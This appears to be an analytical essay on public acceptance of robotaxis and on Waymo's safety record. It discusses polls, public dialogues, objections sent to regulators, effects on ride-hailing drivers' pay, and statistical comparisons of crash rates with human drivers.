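Most people in a city with robotaxis will see them much more often than they ride in them, so whether they come to tolerate the cars depends less on riding in them than on sharing the road with them for months. Long and colleagues note that several studies of surveys by BikePGH, a cycling and walking group in Pittsburgh, found that encounters with the vehicles improved people's attitudes, while another found no substantial improvement. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, took 33 participants to a commercial robotaxi zone to study how pedestrians' trust changes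 at crossings without signals.

The Swiss bus company PostAuto surveyed people in Sion, where its automated buses ran on public roads, and in Lucerne, Schaffhausen and St Gallen. In Sion, 62% had no or very minor concerns about self-driving buses, compared with 51% in the survey as a whole. But interviewers in Sion spoke to people face to face, including some shuttle passengers, while people in the other cities answered by telephone. People may be politer about a local bus when interviewed in person, and Sion may have been more favourable before the buses came.

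A better design would survey randomly chosen residents several times, whether or not they ride the vehicles. Researchers at ETH Zurich began such a study in 2018 around an automated bus in Neuhausen. *Public Opinion on Route 12* reports the first of three planned surveys, in which 1,408 randomly selected people in three municipalities were generally sceptical of full automation.

San Francisco has the best-documented change in opinion. GrowSF, a local political group, has asked voters whether they support letting fully driverless vehicles operate on the city's roads and carry passengers, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares the answers from two years.

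| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Neither | 6% | 4% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44% to 67%. The 2025 poll of 802 voters had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a 23-point rise. The question measures support for permitting the vehicles, not the respondent's own wish to ride in them.

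GrowSF welcomes the result and credits the cars' performance, writing that real-world experience has "won over" the most vocal critics. The polls can't show that those critics changed their minds, because they report totals and don't follow individual voters. Some strong opponents may have become mild ones while mild ones became supporters, and some may have left the city. Riding alone is also unlikely to explain the shift. If people changed their minds only after riding, at least 23 of every 100 voters would have had to ride and become supporters, which is 41% of those who didn't support the service in 2023. Many people who never rode probably became supporters too.

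Voters may have changed their minds for reasons other than familiarity. In 2023 Waymo shared the streets with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped its service that autumn after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. By 2025 voters were largely judging Waymo alone. Waymo's own record may also have persuaded them. When pollsters asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing, and only 9% mentioned convenience. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and the pollsters didn't ask opponents for their reasons. Opinion was also softening elsewhere. The share of American drivers who told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2025.

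In 2026 the *San Francisco Chronicle* polled 1,077 registered voters. According to the newspaper's report, carried by the trade magazine Mass Transit, 42% thought self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively, 39% had mixed feelings and 2% weren't sure. Support and opposition were both lower than the 67% and 29% GrowSF found, but opinion may not have changed. The *Chronicle* asked for a general opinion and let people say they had mixed feelings, while GrowSF asked whether the service should be allowed. If about two-thirds of those with mixed feelings would still allow it, the two polls agree.

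The *Chronicle* poll came after a bad few months for Waymo. During power cuts in December, hundreds of its cars had stopped in intersections because they couldn't navigate them without working traffic lights. Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Opinion was still more favourable than not, but without an earlier poll in the same words, we can't tell how much those events lowered it. Opinion also differed widely by political outlook, even among people living in the same city with the same cars on the street. Among moderates, 54% were favourable and 10% against, while among progressives 25% were favourable and 30% against.

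To isolate the effect of the cars, researchers would need to compare opinion in a city that has them with opinion in a similar city that doesn't. A possible starting point in Europe is the Clean Cities Campaign's *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis*, which polled people in nine capitals and found 37% in favour of autonomous vehicles, 35% opposed and 28% undecided. If the campaign repeated the question after robotaxis had reached London but not Sofia, and support had risen by 20 points in London and five in Sofia, the best estimate of the effect of living among them would be 15 points.

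If San Francisco had required majority support, the service would have had to stop in September 2023, when 51% of voters opposed it. The later majority might then never have formed. Whether support that forms after deployment can justify the deployment is a separate question about legitimacy.

### What riders still want

In the Heartbeat survey, riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to trust that AI-powered transport is more reliable and to support public investment in it. But they were no less likely to want communities to have a say, or to want to take manual control if something went wrong.

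This finding is easier to interpret than the gap in comfort. Riding may have built people's trust, or riders may have been enthusiasts from the start, but either way they still want control and oversight. These figures give a company or city no reason to expect demands for regulation to fade as more people ride. A more demanding question might still show a difference between riders and non-riders, because robotaxi passengers can't take the wheel and so already ride without something most of them say they want.

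### From the trial to the service

The vehicles in most of these trials were very unlike a robotaxi.

| Trial | Top speed | Where | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddeu and colleagues | 16 km/h | Disused airfield | Steward and researcher |
| Long and colleagues | 20 km/h | 1.6 km loop on a public road | Attendant |
| Öztürker and colleagues | 16 km/h | 3.1 km public route, no overtaking | Steward and host |
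| Mason and colleagues | About 105 km/h | Highways, towns and gravel | Safety driver, co-pilot and researcher |

Paddeu and colleagues and Mason and colleagues both say that the staff may have influenced people's ratings. A passenger who trusts a shuttle with a steward beside her may be trusting the steward. Removing the staff could lower her trust, and the trial would not measure by how much. Mason and colleagues' safety driver had to keep hands on the controls throughout, so passengers knew a person could step in, even on a fast road.

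Even at low speeds, going faster can reduce trust. On the English airfield, passengers facing forwards rated their trust at 8.74 at 8 km/h and 8.34 at 16 km/h. When they faced backwards, their ratings fell from 8.60 to 6.72. Ratings from a slow shuttle are therefore a poor guide to how much people would trust a car in city traffic. But slow trials may also make the technology look worse than it is. Many of the same passengers said they preferred the higher speed, and some called the lower one boring. In Dunedin, drivers who overtook the slow shuttle caused much of the braking that its passengers disliked.

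The Dunedin rides were also free, as demonstration rides usually are. A free trial doesn't show how many people would pay, and many riders in Wuhan said they would use robotaxis less without the discount. A favourable result from a slow, free and staffed shuttle is therefore evidence that people like that kind of service, but researchers have to study paid services with nobody at the wheel to learn about those.

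Based on the rough rides in their study, Long and colleagues suggest that policymakers test how smoothly a shuttle drives, and how it affects the people around it, before allowing it on public roads. Approval would depend on how the vehicle performs rather than on what passengers think of it.

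## Whose acceptance do the studies leave out?

Acceptance studies mostly ask people whether they would ride in an automated vehicle or buy one, but a resident, a cyclist or a taxi driver may care more about other things. *An acceptance divergence* (Marques dos Santos, Duboz and colleagues, 2022) used five questions from a 2019 survey to group 27,565 Europeans by their acceptance of the vehicles. Three asked people, as potential customers, whether they would use a fully automated vehicle, feel comfortable travelling in one, or consider buying one. Another asked whether they had heard anything about automated vehicles in the past year. Only one asked whether they favoured putting fully automated vehicles on the roads.

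### Users and citizens

This emphasis suits a model of public engagement that Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) criticise in *Rejecting acceptance*. In the model, people become more aware of a technology, then accept it, then adopt it. Under this model, someone who still objects has presumably not heard enough, so the remedy for opposition is more information or a free trial ride.

Stilgoe and Cohen object that acceptance studies treat people only as users, who decide whether to take the ride on offer. People are also citizens, who can ask whether the city should have spent the money on buses, who pays when a self-driving car blocks an ambulance, and whether the cars should come at all.

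They also object that the model treats the technology as already defined. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others, and finds three ideas of how the vehicles will come to work. Some developers expect to handle any road by collecting more data, some plan to master one place at a time, and some want to simplify the roads themselves. Someone who accepts a car that copes with her street as it is might reject one that needs the street fenced off from pedestrians, but a poll about "self-driving cars" doesn't distinguish between the two cars.

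The awareness model still shapes official research. According to the British government's page for the study, *Public attitudes towards self-driving vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2019) examined, among other subjects, what would make the vehicles "more acceptable to the public". In 2022 the department commissioned another round of public events, partly to give more people experience of the vehicles. Its *Great self-driving exploration* starts from the finding that more needs to happen before the public understands and trusts self-driving vehicles.

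The criticism applies more to studies of intention than to other surveys. Tennant, Stares and colleagues set out to question Britons as citizens, and GrowSF asked voters whether the service should run. Asking people only as citizens would also have a drawback, because a majority who never need a robotaxi could vote to end a service that a blind passenger relies on.

### What 158 people asked for

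Stilgoe and Cohen base their argument on two public dialogues they helped run, including the British government's dialogue on connected and automated vehicles. In a public dialogue, ordinary people meet several times to learn about a subject, question specialists and form a view. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports on 15 workshops held in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes between October and December 2018. Each participant was asked to attend for one evening, one full day and one half day.

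Recruiters told people only that the subject was "the future of transport", so that the workshops wouldn't fill up with people who already had views on driverless cars. They paid participants and used quotas to reflect the British population in age, gender, ethnicity and social class. According to McCool's attendance figures, 161 people came to the first workshop and 158 to the last, so hardly anyone dropped out.

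Participants' views of how the vehicles would affect them and their families became less positive after the first workshop, although most people stayed positive throughout. If awareness led steadily to acceptance, their views should have become more positive as they learned more. Whenever specialists answered one set of questions, participants raised new ones. In three of the five places, some or all participants tried a simulator, a slow pod or a highly automated car. This didn't significantly change their views on the main themes, but some came away thinking that full automation was further off than they had assumed. The dialogue had no comparison group, so it can't prove the model wrong, but it gives the model little support.

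Participants also needed less prompting to speak as citizens than is usual at such events. They discussed how the vehicles would affect society, and the organisers had to steer them towards talking about their own journeys. McCool acknowledges that the government's role as host may have encouraged this.

Most participants would be comfortable with a move to automated road transport only on certain conditions. They wanted proof that the vehicles were safe and secure, and benefits that everyone could share. The change had to be good for society and for jobs, and people had to keep control over how they travelled. Participants also wanted to know who would be accountable when something went wrong, and wanted new bodies to oversee the industry. Many thought public transport should come before private automated vehicles, and many wanted retraining for people who might lose their jobs.

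Most surveys would have missed these conditions. The workshop organisers noticed that participants gave fairly positive answers when they voted on keypads but talked mainly about their concerns. Someone who saw only the votes would have concluded that the public was broadly in favour, and would not have known what people wanted in return.

### What San Franciscans wrote to the regulator

In the United States, people can also send their objections to a regulator. The California Public Utilities Commission took public comments before deciding in 2023 whether companies could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In *Resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2024) analysed 328 of these comments, 86% of them from San Francisco residents, and sorted the reasons for opposition into 29 sub-themes. The table shows how often some of these sub-themes came up.

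| Complaint | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Residents had too little say in the decision | 96 |
| General dislike of cars, AVs or AI | 87 |
| Danger to the public | 80 |
| Cars blocking traffic, including emergency vehicles | 78 |
| Harm to public transport and walking | 62 |
| Nobody accountable or liable | 46 |
| Unfair division of costs and benefits | 40 |
| Harm to the economy, mainly lost jobs | 25 |
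| Feeling unsafe near the cars | 7 |

The most common complaint was about how the decision was being made. One resident wrote, in effect, that companies were "foisting" the vehicles on the city without consent, and another said companies were using San Franciscans as "guinea pigs". Others wanted the companies to release their incident data, or suspected that the industry had influenced the regulators. Stilgoe similarly writes in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* that developers use roads as their laboratories. A survey that asks how comfortable people would be as passengers can't measure these objections.

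The comments can't show how common these views were. People who write to a regulator usually feel strongly, and since the comments were public, later writers could borrow from earlier ones. Nordhoff was studying resistance and left out what commenters said about the benefits of the cars, so her study doesn't show the balance of opinion even among those who wrote. GrowSF's poll that September, in which a narrow majority of voters opposed the service, is a better guide to the balance of opinion.

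Even Nordhoff's counts are rough. She used ChatGPT as a second coder, and when it named a sub-theme differently, she asked whether her own label might also fit. A chatbot is likely to say yes to that question, so its agreement is a weak check. Her totals for the four main themes also differ from the sums of their sub-themes. For example, she reports 192 quotations about governance and regulation, but its four sub-themes add up to 227.

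The comments are much better evidence of what can go wrong. One person reported seeing the cars stop in a middle lane at a green light while ambulances were trying to pass. Nordhoff couldn't verify such accounts, but a regulator could, without first knowing how many people had complained. The comments also include people who are easy to overlook when everyone is called a "user". Julia Cardenas, who is blind, welcomes Waymo because no driver can refuse her dog. A blind commenter who works in San Francisco was afraid that one of the cars would hit them and their guide dog at a crossing. A survey of blind people's willingness to ride would have recorded views like Cardenas's but not the fear of being hit.

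### Cones, fires and petitions

Some opponents act instead of writing. In San Francisco, people found they could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Others stepped in front of the cars to test them. Nordhoff describes resistance as ranging from passive (such as delaying) to active (such as forming coalitions) to aggressive (such as sabotage). She argues that researchers should treat resistance as a possible response to legitimate concerns, not just as an obstacle to remove.

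She also places acceptance and resistance at opposite ends of a single scale, which runs from using the system as its designers intended to disuse. This works badly for robotaxis. The San Diego nurse who rides in the cars but petitions to keep them off her daughter's street would count as more accepting than her neighbour, who doesn't ride and has no objection. It makes more sense to treat use and opposition separately, since people can do both or neither.

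Nordhoff argues that models designed to explain why people use a technology can't explain why others resist it. This suggests that resistance isn't simply the reverse of acceptance, because if it were, the same models could explain both.

Attacks on the cars are hard to interpret as opinion. A crowd burned an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown during the Lunar New Year celebrations of February 2024. In June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, which had nothing to do with driverless cars. Counting burned cars as opposition to automation would include people who were angry about something else, or not angry at all. Using cones to stop the cars is a clearer sign of opposition, but a dozen people could stop many cars in one night, so the number of stopped cars is a poor measure of the number of opponents.

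Union campaigns are easier to interpret because the campaigners state what they want. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reported that the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union had asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and grants for displaced drivers. The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the city's airport, according to Landymore's *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (2026). Ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco protested against Waymo in January 2026 and demanded tighter regulation. Like the British participants, the Atlanta drivers are naming terms on which the cars could stay, but they would probably choose "oppose" in a survey that offered only "support" and "oppose".

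### Three kinds of acceptance

Renewable energy researchers faced a similar problem earlier, when wind power was popular in polls but individual wind farms met local opposition. In a 2007 paper, Rolf Wüstenhagen, Maarten Wolsink and Mary Jean Bürer divided social acceptance into three kinds. Applying their division to robotaxis shows which groups each type of study reaches.

| Kind of acceptance | Whose | Evidence for robotaxis |
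|---|---|---|
| Socio-political | The general public, policymakers and interest groups, on the technology and policies for it | National polls, the British dialogue |
| Market | Customers, investors and companies | Intention studies, ridership |
| Community | Residents and local authorities where the project goes | City polls, comments to regulators |

Most academic studies of autonomous vehicles concern market acceptance. A robotaxi service can have plenty of riders and investors while residents object to it, and ridership figures don't measure those objections.

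According to Nordhoff's summary of the 2007 paper, local resistance should be low when people have a fair chance to take part in the decision and when costs and benefits are fairly shared. Her commenters made complaints related to both conditions, and most often complained that they had no say. This is consistent with the theory, but testing it would require comparing cities that gave residents a say with cities that didn't.

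The comparison with wind farms has limits. In 2025, 67% of San Francisco voters supported allowing AVs, compared with 24% of Americans whom YouGov asked about their own cities. Nordhoff suggests that people may oppose AVs more strongly the closer the cars come, as the "not in my backyard" theory predicts. The poll questions differed, and San Franciscans are not typical Americans, but a 43-point gap in the opposite direction is hard to reconcile with the theory.

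The affected community is also harder to define for a robotaxi, which may cross the whole city in a day, than for a wind farm, which has neighbours. The burdens of a robotaxi service can still be concentrated in a few places. Landymore mentions Atlanta residents who complained that Waymo's cars were gathering in their suburban neighbourhoods. A citywide majority could approve of the service without ever seeing this problem.

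### The drivers who did not answer

Ride-hailing drivers stand to lose more than most residents, but surveys can easily miss them. In Cai and Wang's Wuhan survey, only about 20% of drivers responded, compared with 50% of other people. Cai and Wang also handed out their on-site questionnaires at robotaxi pick-up and drop-off points, where they were unlikely to meet people who avoided the service.

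Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 people, 100 of them ride-hailing drivers, and gets the same response rates as in Wuhan. The sample will have 20 drivers and 450 others, so the drivers' share falls from 10% to about 4%. If 80% of drivers and 30% of everyone else oppose the cars, the true level of opposition is 35%:

*(0.80 × 100 + 0.30 × 900) ÷ 1,000 = 35%*

The poll would find 32%:

*(0.80 × 20 + 0.30 × 450) ÷ 470 ≈ 32%*

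The overall result hardly changes, and the pollster could correct it by counting each driver's answer two and a half times. But that works only if the 20 drivers who answered think like the 80 who didn't. If the angriest drivers refused to answer, weighting won't recover their views.

Even if every ride-hailing driver surveyed answered, their views would barely affect the result. If drivers are 1% of a city's adults, a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. If all ten changed from support to opposition, measured support would fall by about one percentage point. A rule that requires majority support can therefore be met however badly deployment affects drivers.

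A study's questions can also leave out people's objections. On the Wuhan study's ten-journey adoption score, a taxi driver who wanted the service banned would get zero, as would a commuter who simply preferred her own car.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

The evidence on whether drivers are losing money is mixed. Gridwise (2026), a company that collects data on gig drivers' trips and earnings, compared five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country. Human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in those cities and by 2.56% nationally. Someone who drives 40 hours a week at two trips an hour would lose about four trips a week at the first rate and two at the second. Hourly pay before tips rose by about 2% nationally but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

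Atlanta was not among the cities where hourly pay fell, although the drivers' union there reports lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares. Landymore reports that the union has no hard data and relies on complaints and on screenshots that drivers share in a group chat. The union may still be right about some members, because average pay can hold steady while drivers who depended on airport trips or late-night fares earn less.

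Gridwise's later analysis, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, finds that San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16% in the two years to the second quarter of 2026. The median price riders paid there stayed at $16.95, but the median fee the ride-hailing platforms kept per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Perhaps Uber and Lyft took a smaller cut to keep drivers and customers as Waymo grew. In Los Angeles, however, Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported from Gridwise's data that drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

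The San Francisco findings don't necessarily conflict, because a driver who works longer hours can earn more in a quarter but less per hour. Gridwise cautions that its comparison of markets can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes. Earnings data also cover only people still driving. If the drivers who lost most have quit, average pay for those who remain could rise, and the people with the strongest complaint would be missing from both the pay figures and the polls.

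### Would dialogue do better?

Public dialogues and citizens' panels, in which a selected group hears evidence and then makes recommendations, avoid some of these problems because they give people time to form a view and let them attach conditions. Nordhoff proposes that researchers test whether methods such as citizens' juries would ease the concerns in her study.

The usual criticism is that such groups are small. McCool says the findings from the 158 participants are illustrative, not statistically representative. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the participants were volunteers. A small sample matters less if the aim is to find out what conditions people would set. A larger survey can then measure how many others share them.

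Organisers also influence a dialogue's findings. The British government originally wanted to ask participants about its own role in developing and deploying the technology. After discussions with policy officials, the project team gave that question lower priority to make time for shared vehicles, a subject that participants rarely raised themselves. Participants still asked for new oversight bodies. The dialogue's title also covered "connected" vehicles, so participants assumed that an automated vehicle must be online to work, and nobody confirmed or corrected this. Some then worried that the whole transport system would stop if the internet failed. The title may therefore have caused part of the public concern that the dialogue recorded.

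The head of the government's centre for automated vehicles chaired the 15-member group that oversaw the dialogue. Its members included people from Ford, a self-driving software company, charities for older people and road safety, and a committee on disabled people's transport, but none from a trade union or a drivers' organisation. Quotas that mirror the population wouldn't bring many professional drivers into the dialogue either. The simplest remedy is to hold separate sessions for the people with the most to lose and report their conclusions separately, so that the majority's views don't obscure them.

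The hardest problem is that a government can listen to the public and change nothing. The independent evaluation, *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (Department for Transport, 2019), found that the dialogue had mainly affected how officials communicated about the technology and made their case for funding, although participants had asked for accountability, fair access and new regulators. The evaluators finished within weeks of the main report, too soon to see any effect on legislation, but they thought closer links to policy-making would have given the dialogue more influence.

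Stilgoe and Cohen acknowledge that dialogue requires openness from policymakers, and they suggest judging whether all of a technology's governance takes place "in dialogue", instead of judging each event separately. This standard is demanding and hard to check. A government could start by promising, before a dialogue begins, to answer each of the participants' conditions in writing and give reasons for any it rejects.

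Some conditions would be harder to meet than others. Participants in all five places raised safety more consistently than any other subject, and most didn't think it was enough for the new vehicles to be safer on average than existing ones. They disagreed about how safe the vehicles would need to be.

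## What can demonstrated safety show, and how safe is safe enough?

To decide whether driverless cars are safe enough, a regulator needs an estimate of how often the cars cause harm and a threshold to compare it with. Demonstrated safety is evidence, from operation or testing, that a system causes no more than a stated level of harm. Crash records can provide this evidence once someone has set the level.

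### Miles without a death

Road deaths are rare per mile. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would take about 6,800 years to cover the average distance per death. A few million miles without a death are therefore almost no evidence that a car is safe.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out how many miles would be enough. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, with R deaths per mile. The chance that they cover one mile without a death is 1 − R, and the chance that they cover N miles is (1 − R) multiplied by itself N times. When R is tiny, that is almost exactly e^(−RN), which shrinks as the miles add up. To be confident at level C that the cars are safer than this, a tester needs enough miles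 for such a lucky run to have a chance of only 1 − C:

*e^(−RN) = 1 − C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the mileage:

*N = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R*

With 95% confidence and the 2013 death rate, this comes to:

*N = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of their study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release.

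Companies then released driverless cars anyway and accumulated the miles by carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At its rate of over 4 million miles a week, the total passed 275 million in July and would have reached about 360 million by early December.

That doesn't settle the question, because the formula works only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding driver ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo was standing still, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to count this one. Kalra and Paddock give a more general formula that allows for deaths, and each death raises the mileage needed for 95% confidence.

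| Deaths in the record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The number of miles required also depends on which human death rate is used. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that the 1.09 figure should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, that would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. The US death rate has also risen since 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, which would lower the requirement to 224 million miles, because it takes fewer miles to show that a system beats a higher death rate.

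A better comparison uses the kind of streets where the cars run. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. In the same urban areas, excluding freeways, they counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, partly because a crash between two cars involves two drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had been in at most one. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test fatal crashes separately.

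Showing that the cars are safer by a particular margin takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. If the death rate were 50% below the human rate, the same equation gives about 1.1 billion miles.

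These figures assume that nothing was known about the cars before they took to the road. A researcher who discusses Kalra and Paddock in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* finds this unrealistic, since no company would launch a vehicle without other reasons for confidence in it. It is better to ask how much the miles driven add to those reasons.

Suppose the cars are either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who began with even odds should be about 89% sure the cars are the safer kind, and someone who began 90% sure should be almost 99% sure. The conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence the earlier evidence deserved, a weakness the researcher accepts, and the company holds most of that evidence.

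### Waymo's record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can draw conclusions from them sooner. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers all its driverless miles, except on freeways, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from its percentages. The 95% intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human figure as exact.

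| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, whether or not they were in its car. The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected of human drivers. They were in seven involving pedestrians, against 93 expected, and nine involving cyclists, against 65. But they were in 88 rear-end crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, which is unsurprising because careful driving can't stop the driver behind from hitting the car.

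The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). The paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Companies must report crashes involving their automated vehicles to federal regulators, and until 2025 these included trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report crashes that minor. The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, events on private land, events that weren't crashes and those where a person was driving, which left 736.

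The three of them then read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers in 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was about the same as for human drivers, but that estimate is based on two crashes.

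For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, which would mean that Waymo did worse than human drivers, but that figure comes from only three crashes. Its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could be hitting cyclists about a third as often as human drivers or almost four times as often. Waymo's larger record, with 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists, is better evidence.

### Which human?

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and the estimate depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Using police records for San Francisco, Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27.

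Most of the gap comes from two decisions. Waymo adds crashes to the human total because Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, which multiplies the human rate by almost 1.5. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are often dense and dangerous. The IIHS researchers instead corrected for the difference in reporting by removing Waymo's minor crashes, and used an urban area that extends across the bay to Oakland.

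Each decision is defensible, but Waymo's makes its cars look better in San Francisco, with a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Even in the least favourable comparison, between Waymo's own count of its injury crashes across all cities (0.67 per million miles) and the IIHS human rate (1.49), Waymo's rate is 55% lower. The benchmark therefore affects how much safer the cars look but is unlikely to reverse the result.

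Another dispute is over which human drivers autonomous systems should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, called the human driver too low a bar in its report on the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a service "safe". They treat how people drive and how well they could drive as separate, legitimate questions.

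Researchers can only partly compare autonomous cars with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo have instead compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven vehicles, which have more safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models. The age of the vehicles therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

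Human crash rates also vary with the time of day, and a study by Waymo found that they peak between midnight and 4 a.m. A robotaxi that works late should therefore be compared with a higher human crash rate than one that works at noon, but Waymo's main comparison uses annual traffic averages, which can't account for this. If Waymo does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison probably understates its safety relative to theirs.

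### Objections to the record

**Company data.** Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage too. Waymo would find it hard to hide an injury crash, because the other people involved can call the police or a lawyer. Mileage is harder for outsiders to check. Company reports can also be incomplete. Federal regulators reached a settlement with Cruise after it failed to report fully how its car had dragged a pedestrian.

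The data on other companies are less complete. Cruise's driverless cars were in 41 of the crashes that IIHS thought worth reporting to the police, but Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which needs no mileage and covers every company that files reports. But a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make every company report its miles.

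Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars stay on city streets the company has mapped in advance. Waymo replies that it compares them with human drivers in the same places. That answers the objection that the comparison is unfair, but the result still applies only to those places. None of the five cities in Waymo's record gets much snow, but the company has been carrying passengers in Denver since September. The record is weak evidence about how safely the cars drive there in winter, though it is good evidence about driving in dry weather in Phoenix.

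**Changing software.** Waymo's crash figures combine all its miles, though it has changed the software many times. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay in a newsletter about AV safety, warns that a single update could introduce a serious fault into a fleet with an excellent average. Waymo says it reviews each release before use. Its record offers some support for this, because the reductions in crashes have barely changed as the miles have grown. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, and at 271.3 million the figures were 93% and 82%.

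Steady averages don't guarantee that the next release will be safe. But Waymo's cars are in about 2.7 injury crashes a week at current mileage, so if an update doubled that rate across the fleet, the increase would probably be detectable within a month or so. A doubling of the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

A robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had no occupants, and 81% of their crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Part of the fall in injuries therefore comes from the cars being empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell, by 82%.

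Extra traffic could also offset some of the safety benefit. With injury crashes down 82% per mile, 100 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. If fewer than 18 of those 100 miles replaced human driving, and the rest replaced bus rides or walks, injury crashes would rise overall. That seems unlikely for a service that competes with taxis, but crash rates alone can't rule it out.

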